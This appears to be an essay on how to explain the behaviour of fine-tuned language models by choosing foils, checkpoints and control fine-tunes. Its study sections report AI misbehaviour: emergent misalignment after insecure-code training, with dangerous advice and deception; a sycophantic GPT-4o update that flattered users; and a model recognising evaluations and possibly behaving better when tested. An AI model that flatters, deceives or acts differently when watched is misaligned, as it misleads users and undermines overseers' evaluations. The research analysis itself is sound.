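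The answers match because the same program handled both images, and the fly in the second image has exactly the features that the first image would have needed. Miller proves more generally that if we give the first case the second case's values for every difference the bi-factual answer cites, the first case will produce the second case's outcome. Changing only some of those values may not be enough.

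A bi-factual answer also answers the counterfactual question when the two cases differ in no other relevant way. A control fine-tune of A can meet this condition, but a control fine-tune of B can't, because the pretrained model differs as well as the data. An answer to the counterfactual question doesn't always answer a bi-factual one. For example, "bad advice rather than control data" answers the counterfactual question about A, but not the bi-factual question of why A and B behave differently after the same bad advice.

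Two single replies usually differ in more than the factor being compared, because U includes the random numbers used to sample each reply. Rates over many runs are better evidence because they average over the values of U.

### Two pretrained models and two datasets

Suppose a team fine-tunes A and B on each dataset and measures how often each of the four resulting models gives dangerous advice. The rates are invented, and we can treat them as exact.

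| Pretrained model | Bad advice | Control data | Data contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| B | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Model contrast (A minus B) | 52 points | 0 points | Interaction: 52 points |

We can ask why A misbehaves in 60% of its replies after training on bad advice but in only 5% after training on control data. These two cases differ only in the data, and the contrast is 60 − 5 = 55 points. We can also ask why A misbehaves more than B, which was trained on the same bad advice but misbehaves in only 8% of its replies. Here the only difference is the pretrained model, and the contrast is 60 − 8 = 52 points.

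The interaction measures how much the effect of the data depends on the pretrained model:

(60 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 55 − 3 = 52 points

We get the same number (52 − 0) by asking how much the effect of the pretrained model depends on the data. The interaction equals the 52-point model contrast only because A and B have the same rate after control data. If B's control rate had been 2%, the interaction would have been 49 points and the model contrast would still have been 52.

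Measuring in percentage points didn't create the interaction. As a ratio, bad advice multiplies A's rate by 12 and B's by only 1.6.

### Why nobody can divide up the 60%

The contrasts, 55 and 52, can't be the shares of the 60% due to the data and to the pretrained model, because they add up to 107.

Suppose A gives dangerous advice on 60 of 100 runs after training on the bad data. On the same runs, the control version of A would have given it only 5 times, so at least 55 of the 60 dangerous replies depended on the bad data. B would have given it only 8 times after the same training, so at least 52 of the 60 depended on starting from A rather than B. At least 47 of the 60 must therefore have depended on both. Assigning those replies to one factor would ignore the fact that changing the other would also have prevented them.

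When several causes produce an effect, we can sometimes divide the effect among them. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Classical physics has one law for the force that mass produces and another for the force that charge produces. Each force has a value whether or not the other is present, and the two add together, so it makes sense to ask which contributes more. Bad advice has no such value of its own, since it adds 55 points to A and 3 to B.

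Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argues that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign amounts to them for an individual event. He gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks is a senseless way to divide the credit. Lewontin was criticizing the practice of dividing human traits between genes and environment.

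Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking instead how much of the variation in people's heights goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population. The same is true of the table. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 548. The data accounts for 38% of it, and the pretrained model and the interaction account for 31% each. If developers instead build nine tenths of their models from B, still using each dataset half the time, the data's share falls to 12% and the other two rise to 44% each, although none of the four rates has changed.

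Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. If every developer in the evenly mixed population switched to the bad advice, the data would no longer vary, but the total variance would rise from 548 to 676. Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The two-by-two table is a small norm of reaction for fine-tuning.

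We could still divide the 55 points between the data and the pretrained model by convention. If we start from B with control data and move to A with bad advice, changing the data first adds 3 points, and then changing the pretrained model adds 52. In the other order, changing the pretrained model adds nothing, and then changing the data adds 55. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders, which gives 29 points to the data and 26 to the pretrained model. This division may be fair, but it doesn't predict the effect of replacing A's bad advice with control data, which lowers the rate by 55 points rather than 29.

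Philosophers still disagree about whether causes come in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that for single events they do not, partly because the proposed measures give very different results. Some measure how necessary a cause was, and others measure how close it came to being sufficient. In the table, both factors score very high on necessity, since removing either one takes away at least 52 of the 60 points. They score very low on sufficiency, because bad advice without A adds 3 points and A without bad advice adds none.

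Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no one correct measure. Scientists often face more causes than they can handle and need a way to decide which to act on. That is a good reason to report the 55 points to someone who can change only the data, and the 52 to someone who can change only the pretrained model. But neither number is a share of the 60%, and Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

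### Does a new foil change the causes?

Suppose two people discuss A's 60% rate. One compares the dataset with the control data and says, "This dataset caused the misbehaviour." The other compares it with a second collection of equally bad advice, which also gives A a 60% rate (another invented number). She says, "No, this dataset didn't cause it. Any bad advice would have done the same." They may agree about the facts and differ only in what they compare the dataset with.

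On Lewis's view, the dataset is part of the causal history of the misbehaviour whichever foil we choose, and changing the foil changes only the question.

Others hold that causation itself is contrastive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists three versions. In one, inspired by van Fraassen, c causes e rather than e\*. In another, based on Christopher Hitchcock's work on probability, c rather than c\* causes e. Jonathan Schaffer combines the two: c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. Hitchcock writes in *Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011) that he and Schaffer have both argued that causation has a contrastive structure.

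For Schaffer, "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*" is true, roughly, if e\* would have occurred had c\* occurred. "This dataset rather than the control data caused a rate of 60% rather than 5%" passes this test. "This dataset rather than the other bad one caused a rate of 60% rather than 5%" fails it, because the other dataset would also have led to 60%. "This dataset caused the misbehaviour" leaves out both contrasts, so listeners have to infer them from the conversation. Two people can therefore seem to contradict each other and both be right, because they have different contrasts in mind.

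Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, defend a view closer to Lewis's. They hold that c causes e if some relevant change to c would have made a significant difference to e, and that removing c entirely is always a relevant change. On this view, the dataset is a cause in both conversations, as long as A would rarely have misbehaved without it. What the second speaker said is then false, though she may have meant that the choice between the two bad datasets made no difference, which is true.

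They also complain that people arguing for Schaffer's side often change the circumstances when they should change only the conversation. The same mistake is easy to make with the table. "Bad advice causes frequent misbehaviour" is true of A and false of B, but this proves nothing about context, because A and B are different models and both sides expect the facts about them to differ. A proper test has to stay within one cell of the table and change only the conversation, as in the conversation about the two bad datasets.

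Hitchcock's version is easiest to see with more than two values. Suppose a third dataset is half bad advice and half good, and gives A a rate of 30% (also invented). Whether this dataset causes misbehaviour depends on which dataset it is compared with, because it raises the rate by 25 points relative to the control data but lowers it by 30 points relative to the fully bad data.

James Woodward's theory doesn't require settling what the short sentence means. As Montminy and Russo describe it, causes are handles for manipulating their effects. On this approach, a precise causal claim describes changing a variable from one specified value to another. Changing D from control data to bad advice, with M held at A, raises the rate from 5% to 60%. Changing D from one bad dataset to the other doesn't change the rate. Lewis and Schaffer could both accept these statements, which follow from f regardless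 of who is speaking. Anyone reporting what fine-tuning did can therefore avoid the dispute by stating both values and whatever was held fixed.

The dispute does matter for chains of causes. Suppose fine-tuning made a model answer in one sentence rather than a paragraph, and answering in one sentence rather than declining led a patient to stay at home. It doesn't follow that fine-tuning led him to stay at home, since a paragraph might have led him to do the same. Schaffer thinks such inferences fail because the middle contrast shifts, here from "a paragraph" to "declining", and that they are sound when it stays the same. Montminy and Russo think causes that make a difference don't always form chains of this kind. Either way, a team tracing a behaviour back through several stages of training should check that each stage explains the contrast that the next one starts from.

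### Normal cases as the default foil

Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe propose that when nobody states a foil, we compare what happened with what would have been normal, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. Montminy and Russo also use norms to decide which changes are relevant, but theirs are general human norms, which stay the same across conversations.

For a company that builds everything from A and normally trains on good advice, the normal case is A with control data. It would name the bad advice as the cause of the 60% rate, and the contrast is 55 points. For a laboratory that trains every new pretrained model on the same bad advice as a stress test, and has come to expect results like B's, the normal case is B with bad advice. It would name the use of A as the cause, and the contrast is 52 points. The two groups would give different causes for the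 same rate while agreeing on every number in the table.

If the normal case is B with control data, both factors are abnormal. Miller reports Germund Hesslow's condition that a cause can explain why one thing differs from a group of normal cases only if those cases would have had the same outcome with the cause present. Bad advice alone does not meet this condition, because it would have raised B's rate only to 8%. Starting from A alone does not meet it either, because A's rate with control data is 5%. Only the combination does, so an explanation based on this normal case has to cite A and the bad advice together.

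Experiments support the idea that what is normal influences which cause people choose. Illari and colleagues describe a game in which a player wins only by rolling a six and tossing heads. People rate the six as more of a cause than the heads because it was less likely. When either event is enough to win and both happen, they rate the more likely one higher. The table resembles the case where both are needed, because the rate is high only for A with bad advice. We should therefore expect people to blame the data where bad data is rare, and the pretrained model where A is rare. These judgments would reflect how common each factor is, so they would be misleading as estimates of its effect.

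The foil people have in mind when they ask why something happened matches what others think could have happened instead more closely than what others expected to happen. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave about 200 people 15 short stories, including one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose what someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" meant, such as why she opened it rather than turn on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated at 0.82 with judgments of what could have happened instead, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what might happen next.

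The alternative a reader has in mind probably depends on which models he has seen. If he knows only A and its control, he is likely to take "why does it misbehave?" as a question about the data. He is more likely to take it as a question about the pretrained model if he has just seen B go through the same training with little harm.

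## Comparing with an earlier version of the same model

Developers save checkpoints as they train, so the easiest reference model to get is usually an earlier version of the model they want to explain. Suppose the model that tells the patient to wait went through pretraining, training to follow instructions, safety training, and then fine-tuning on medical advice. Its developer could compare it with the checkpoint saved just before the medical stage, with the pretrained model, or with a new model trained through every stage except one.

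The checkpoint from just before the medical stage has the same training history as the final model up to that point, including chance details such as the random order of the earlier examples. Any difference between them must therefore come from the medical stage, but finding out which part of that stage mattered requires a control fine-tune.

Comparing with the pretrained model holds only pretraining fixed. If the final model's answer is "wait" and the pretrained model's isn't, any of the three later stages, or a combination of them, could be responsible. The pretrained model may not show the foil behaviour either. Given the patient's message, it might continue with a second patient's message, as on a health forum, and never give advice. The pretrained model is a better reference for broad questions, such as whether a prejudice in the final model's answers existed before any fine-tuning.

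A model retrained without the safety stage has the same pretraining and instruction training as the final model. Its medical stage also uses the same examples and settings, but starts from different weights.

### When a change counts as a shift

Ciaperoni and colleagues choose the reference model by measurement. Their rule compares each version of a model, Mₜ, with the version just before it on the behaviour metric B:

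ΔB(Mₜ) = B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)

If the change is larger than the threshold, it counts as a shift, and Mₜ₋₁ becomes the reference model for explaining Mₜ. This stops an analyst from picking whichever earlier version gives the most appealing explanation, and it leaves only one intervention between the two models.

The rule treats B as known, but in practice B is an estimate. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care on 29% of 93 urgent prompts, and after fine-tuning the rate fell by more than their threshold of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 8.6 to 29 points, so the true fall could be slightly below the threshold.

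Gradual change is a bigger problem. Suppose four successive versions recommend urgent care in 90%, 82%, 74% and 66% of the cases that need it, and the threshold is again 10 points. Each update lowers the rate by 8 points, so no step counts as a shift and the rule never selects a reference model. Yet the rate falls by 24 points in total, and the share of urgent cases the model misses rises from 10% to 34%.

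Whether a change counts as a shift also depends on how often the developer saves the model. If the team had not kept the second version, the fall from 90% to 74% would have counted as one. With enough checkpoints, almost any change breaks up into steps that are each too small to count as a shift.

One remedy is to also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the last version that passed a safety review. With the 90% version as the reference, the third version crosses the threshold. But two updates separate these models, and the comparison can't show which one mattered. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest that statistical methods for detecting change points can help find candidate shifts. Those methods are useful when noise hides an abrupt fall, but here the three falls are equal, so none is abrupt.

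OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of drift. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The habit "crept in subtly", whereas many bugs show up as a sudden drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time. A threshold in percentage points could easily miss such a rise. If a word goes from 0.1% of replies to 0.275% (again, invented figures), its use rises by 175% but by less than 0.2 percentage points.

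The best clue came from comparing different uses of the same model. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI then found that a reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score outputs with creature words more highly. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

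### Stages whose effects do not add up

Even when one training stage clearly shifts a model's behavior, other stages may also be worth changing. Suppose a developer trains a model in stage A and then in stage B, and measures how often it gives dangerous advice.

| Stages included | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A only | 10% |
| B only | 15% |
| Both | 50% |

Between consecutive versions, A adds 5 points to the rate and B adds 40. With a threshold of 10 points, only B counts as a shift, so the checkpoint after A becomes the reference model and A is not investigated. But if the developer had skipped A and kept B, the rate would have been 15% instead of 50%. Removing A therefore lowers the rate by 35 points, nearly as much as removing B.

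The total change is only 45 points, so the stages interact, just as the data and the pretrained model did in the earlier two-by-two table. The changes between consecutive versions add up to the total, here 5 + 40 = 45, but they depend on the order of the stages, so they don't divide the total fairly between them. If B had come first and the final rate had been the same, B would have added 10 points and A 35.

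Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, which the company withdrew, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

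Testing each change alone is like measuring only the 10% and the 15% in the table, which can't reveal the 50%. A simpler possibility is that each change added a little sycophancy and the effects added up, which OpenAI missed because its launch process had no test for sycophancy. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have had to measure sycophancy in models with only some of the changes. It could fix the immediate problem without knowing the answer, because going back to the previous version removed all the changes at once.

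### Estimating the effect of removing a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage by what would happen without it. They use the potential-outcomes framework from statistics, in which the effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. Here the treatment is a stage S, which is a set of training steps, and its effect is

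τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

where θ is the final weights, x is a test example and γ is a measure of performance, such as the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. "Without S" means that training skips the steps in S, leaves the weights as they were, and then carries on with the later steps. If we use the rate of dangerous advice in place of γ, the effect of A is 35 points and the effect of B is 40.

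The definition gives a true but not very useful answer when applied to pretraining. A model that skipped pretraining would start fine-tuning from random weights and would probably never write a sensible sentence, so nearly everything the final model does would count as an effect of pretraining.

Retraining a model once for every stage is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effects from records of the original training run. Each training step t changes the weights by a known amount. Their method follows that change through all the later steps, using the curvature of the loss to approximate how much each later step enlarges or shrinks it. The result, Eₜ, estimates how much step t changed the final weights. Multiplying it by the gradient of γ, which measures how performance responds to small changes in the weights, gives the step's estimated effect on performance:

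τ̂ₜ = ∇γ(x, θ) · Eₜ

The estimate for a whole stage is the sum of the estimates for its steps. Eₜ doesn't depend on the test example, so the developer can compute it once and reuse it. The calculation also accounts for the learning rate, weight decay and momentum (the part of each update carried over from earlier ones).

This is a first-order approximation, which works best when the changes are small. Because the method adds up the steps, it also can't represent the interaction in the table. Even if it estimated the effects of A and B perfectly, at 35 and 40 points, it would predict that removing both lowers the rate by 75 points, from 50% to −25%.

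Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error. The limit grows with the square of the size of the stage's updates and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Early stages should therefore be the hardest to assess.

To test the estimates, they trained models in three stages, saved a checkpoint at each boundary, and then retrained them with one stage missing. The next stage resumed from the last checkpoint before the missing one, with the same data and settings, and with the momentum and learning-rate schedule reset. They then compared the estimated effects on a set of test examples with the effects they found by retraining. The correlations were:

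| Task | Without stage 1 | Without stage 2 | Without stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Most of these correlations are high, but the X-ray results show that the last stage isn't always the easiest to estimate. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because the correlation would still be perfect if every estimate were twice the true effect.

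Another experiment gives some evidence that the estimates can guide decisions. Zhang and colleagues divided the toxicity model's training into ten stages and estimated how much each had contributed to the model's tendency to pick up on religious terms, which it could wrongly use as a sign of toxicity. This tendency weakened when they retrained the model without the three stages that had contributed most, and strengthened when they retrained it without the two stages that had counteracted the tendency.

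The method is less useful when the cause is spread throughout training. When the researchers mixed poisoned images into every batch, the scores no longer separated harmful batches from harmless ones. The method also requires detailed records of training, which outside investigators seldom have. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it will work for large models. The image tasks in the table used only 1,000 images per stage, and the largest language model in their scaling tests had 410 million parameters.

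### Does the retrained model share enough history?

Leaving out the last stage gives the checkpoint before it, which shares all of its history with the final model. If the developer leaves out an earlier stage, every later update starts from different weights. Suppose the patient's model is retrained without its earlier safety stage. Both versions go through a medical stage with the same examples, but those examples may have affected the two models quite differently.

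This doesn't matter if the developer wants to know whether the final model would still say "wait" without the safety stage. Any change in what the medical stage does is caused by the safety stage's absence, so it is part of the safety stage's effect. It matters more if the developer wants to find the internal change responsible, because the two models' weights may differ in many ways unrelated to chest pain, especially if a lot of training follows the missing stage.

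Reinforcement learning makes the later stages harder to hold fixed, because the model trains on its own attempts, and a model that skipped an earlier stage will write different ones. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem when the examples come from earlier models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with the Nerdy personality. A developer who removed the Nerdy reward could reuse examples written by models trained with it, which would preserve some of the reward's influence, or have new examples written, which would change the later data too. Either could count as training "without the reward", so anyone reporting the result needs to specify which they did.

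The two models may also differ by chance, since a second training run may use a different random order or sample different attempts. The developer can check for this by also retraining with all the stages. If that model gives dangerous advice about as often as the original, and the model trained without the stage gives it much less often, the missing stage is the likely reason. Several runs of each kind would make this more certain.

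### Which snapshots developers compare

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report, compares the final model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with an early snapshot from post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Anthropic used the snapshot to study how training had shaped the model.

On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, internal features related to fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that had strengthened most since the early snapshot. The final model was also more likely to say it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests. The comparison covers all the training between the two snapshots, so it doesn't show what caused the change. One possible cause is training on similar scenarios, since Anthropic says some of the test scenarios closely resembled ones it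 had used in training.

On ordinary chat questions, by contrast, the features that changed most mainly represented the format of a conversation, such as the markers for whose turn it was. Little changed on documents like those used in pretraining. A comparison with the pretrained model would probably show even more differences in format, because that model was not trained as a chat assistant.

Anthropic also used a technique that exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs. The exaggerated model was blunter whether the reference was the early snapshot or Claude Sonnet 4. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, but that comparison can't show when the bluntness arose. The comparison with the early snapshot suggests that at least some of the bluntness came from post-training after that snapshot.

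In one analysis, Anthropic tested whether the features linked to recognizing a test could predict misconduct in replies that didn't mention being tested. Too few of the final model's replies fit that description, so the researchers used 1,000 replies from the early snapshot alone. The features predicted misconduct only weakly, though better than chance. This is direct evidence about the early snapshot, and applying it to the final model assumes that later training didn't change how the features affect behaviour.

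Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. It also mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Comparing that version with the final model could show what the safeguards prevent, if the two differ in nothing else.

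## Comparing with a control fine-tune

Comparing the patient's model with the checkpoint from just before the medical stage can't show whether the bad advice made the model answer "wait", or whether any further training on medical questions would have done so. A control fine-tune is trained from that checkpoint on good answers to the same questions, so only the difference in training answers can explain why the two fine-tuned models respond differently.

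*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare a fine-tuned model only with its earlier checkpoint. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four language models on programming answers with security flaws, and separately on answers without them. Each model then played 100 characters and answered a questionnaire about moral values ten times per character. They measured consistency as one divided by the average spread (standard deviation) of the repeated answers. Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Anyone who compared the insecure-code models only with the originals would have attributed the whole drop to the security flaws.

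The share of the damage attributed to the flaws depends on the scale. Consistency fell by 75% with insecure code and by 60% with secure code, which attributes a fifth of the fall to the flaws. Those falls correspond to the spread of the answers becoming 4 times and 2.5 times as large, which attributes half of the increase to the flaws. On either scale, insecure code made the answers less consistent than secure code did.

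Costa and Vicente also asked the models open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit human values and interests.

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

After fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen3's score is 32 points below the original model's but only 21 points below that of the control, which was fine-tuned on secure code. Comparing with the original model therefore overstates the effect of the code being insecure. For GPT-4o, the same comparison understates the effect, giving a gap of 25.5 points instead of 28, because fine-tuning on secure code slightly raised the score.

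### Insecure code and its two controls

The low scores in the last column are an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the models in the original experiments gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

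*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets behind those experiments. In the insecure dataset, users ask for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without warning them. In the first control, the assistant supplies secure code. In the second, the assistant supplies the same insecure code, but users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original work. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated both controls with GPT-4.1, misalignment rates on the standard questions were close to zero.

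Each control lets us answer a different question. Suppose we ask why the insecure-code model gives misaligned answers when the secure-code model gives aligned ones. The security flaws are the natural answer if the users' requests were the same in both datasets, but accounts of this differ. Dubiński and colleagues say that the secure code responds to the same prompts, while Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that the two datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. If the overlap is that small, the requests could also contribute to the difference.

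*Why does the insecure-code model give misaligned answers, when the model trained on requested insecure code gives aligned ones?* The flaws can't explain this contrast, because both models trained on the same flawed code. The difference is whether the user asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the user requests insecure code, the answer is consistent with an assistant that isn't malicious. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation: an answer that the prompt calls for is less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They also found that the two models wrote insecure code about as often as each other. The requested-code model had therefore learned the narrow task, so a failure to learn can't explain its good behaviour elsewhere.

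Together, the two controls suggest that misalignment on ordinary questions requires both the flaws and the absence of a request for them. Either one alone has little effect, as with bad advice and pretrained model A in the earlier invented table.

Dubiński and colleagues put the same ordinary questions inside a prompt that mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on requested insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. Without the secure-code control, the classroom prompt alone could have explained these answers. So for GPT-4.1, the users' requests for insecure code seem to have limited much of the misalignment to situations that resemble training, rather than preventing it. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, giving misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the classroom prompt.

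### A benchmark with matched controls

Schreiber and Goldstein build the control into their definition of emergent misalignment. They require a statistically significant gap in alignment between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code, because even secure code can reduce alignment somewhat. They tested 12 open models with two random seeds each (numbers that fix the random choices made in training). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap on both seeds.

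Domingues and colleagues extended the use of controls to many kinds of data. Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight open models and thirteen harmful datasets, on subjects from car repair to law. All the datasets except insecure code have a control with the same prompts and good answers. The benchmark tests each model for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and leaves out test questions on the subject of the training data. A model that learned to give bad medical advice is therefore not counted as misaligned just for giving more of it.

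For each behaviour, the researchers compare the rate r after fine-tuning with the rate before it, as a share of the room the rate had to rise:

shift = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time, and a negative shift means the model improved. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% would give a shift of 0.25, while a rise from 0% to 10% would give 0.10.

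The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the controls, so merely training on these subjects in these formats did little harm on average. Some of the benchmark's test questions invite bad behaviour, but if the questions alone were responsible for the high scores, the controls should have scored high as well.

The deception results show why it helps to report the original model alongside the control. The harmful fine-tunes shifted by 0.429 and the controls by −0.114, a gap of 0.543. About a fifth of that gap comes from controls that became less deceptive than the models they started from. Calling the control a "placebo" can be misleading, since a sugar pill is meant to do nothing, while good answers may teach a model something. Someone who wants to know how much harm the data did to the original model needs the 0.429 shift, because the 0.543 gap compares training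 on harmful answers with training on good ones.

Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after control training on *secure* code, slightly more than the average harmful fine-tune, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Harmful data also changed Ministral more than any other model, with an average shift of 0.565, so its control moved about half as far as its harmful fine-tunes. But if secure code can shift it this much, some of its shift after insecure code may come from training on code in general. Domingues and colleagues treat this as a possible confound and note that the secure-code dataset is the only control that doesn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts.

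Chance could also explain the result, because the benchmark has only one training run for each model and dataset. According to the main description, each control used the same seed as its harmful counterpart, but an appendix lists the seed as a difference between them. More runs of Ministral on secure code would show whether the result is typical.

### Controls for claims about further training

A control can also test whether an effect comes from further training in general. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) studied whether fine-tuning's changes to a model's later layers work only in combination with its changes to the earlier layers. He measured how much the later layers of a fine-tuned model favoured that model's preferred token, first with input from its own earlier layers and then with input from the pretrained model's. The difference between the two measurements,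 in logits, is large if the later changes depend on the earlier ones.

For seven published models, all descended from Llama-3.1-8B, the difference ranged from −0.54 to +2.20. To check whether any further training would make later layers depend on earlier ones, Zhou continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B separately on code and on biomedical text. Both resulting models got measurably better at predicting text in their field, but the differences were only −0.002 and +0.018.

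These controls show that further training doesn't always produce the effect. They can't show which part of the published models' training produced it, because those models differ in their data, training methods and update sizes. Zhou therefore trained a closely matched pair of models on the same problems with identical answers. One model's prompts asked for the output format, such as JSON or XML, in ordinary language, and the other model's prompts used made-up codes. The later layers depended more on the earlier ones in the model trained with codes, by 4.18 logits for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.56 for Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, the increase ranged from 3.05 to 9.50 across seeds, so a single pair of runs could have given a very different estimate.

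### When different recipes improve the same problems

Developers often credit a new training recipe with the problems their model has learned to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tests how much of the same gain other recipes produce. Duan collected eighteen post-training runs on two small math models, most of them reinforcement learning runs by different groups. For problems the starting model rarely solved, he measured how much each run raised the success rate.

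The average gains were highly reproducible. Duan estimated a "noise ceiling", the highest correlation any prediction could be expected to reach with the runs' average gains, of about 0.9 for both models. Individual runs agreed much less, with only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains shared across independent runs on the first model and 36% on the second.

Both results can be true because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each run. If a share s of one run's variation is common to all of them, the reliability of an average over k runs is

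R = ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

and the ceiling is the square root of R. For the second model, s is 0.36 and there were eight independent runs, so R is about 0.82 and the ceiling about 0.90. With a single run, R would be 0.36 and the ceiling only 0.60.

Suppose a recipe raises a model's success rate on some problem from 5% to 35%, while other recipes applied to the same starting model raise it to 30% on average (invented numbers). The training run caused a gain of 30 points over the starting model, but only 5 over the average of the other recipes, and those 5 may be due to chance. "Our recipe taught the model to solve this" correctly explains why the model now solves a problem it used to fail, but it is a poor reason to use this recipe rather than another.

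The shared gains are consistent with the recipe having an effect, since each model improved because of its own training, just as Smith and Jones would each have got paresis from his own syphilis. But only something the runs have in common can explain the shared part. One candidate is the starting model, since average gains on Duan's two starting models correlated at only 0.25. Another is that the runs generally rewarded correct answers, although some models improve even with random rewards. The common factor may also be superficial. On many problems, part of the gain came from reinforcement learning correcting the second starting model's failure to finish with an answer in the required form. Duan left the worst-affected problems out of his main analysis for this reason.

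More than half of a single run's variation was neither shared nor due to the limited number of test attempts. This variation may have come from the recipe, the seed or both. To credit the recipe, a developer would have to repeat it with other seeds and find that the same problems improve each time.

Comparing several fine-tuned models with one checkpoint can make the runs seem to agree more than they do. If the starting model happens to do unusually badly on a problem when it is tested, every later model appears to have improved on that problem. When Duan used separate measurements of the starting model for the two sides of each comparison, the ceilings fell from about 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.84, so most of the agreement remained.

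### Choosing a control

The right control depends on which explanation a developer wants to test. For the model trained on bad medical advice, there are three obvious choices:

| Control | What it shares with the fine-tuned model | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good medical advice | Starting checkpoint, amount of training, topic, format | The quality of the advice, and whatever goes with it, such as length or confidence |
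| Good cooking advice | Starting checkpoint, amount of training, format | Topic or quality |
| The same bad advice with another seed | Everything except the random choices in training | Chance |

The control with good medical advice is usually the best test of whether the bad advice caused a change. It still needs checking, because good answers may differ from bad ones in other ways. If good answers are longer and mention doctors more often, the control can't separate the effects of these features from the effect of the advice's quality. A developer could match the lengths, but perhaps not the mentions of doctors, since sending people to a doctor is part of good advice.

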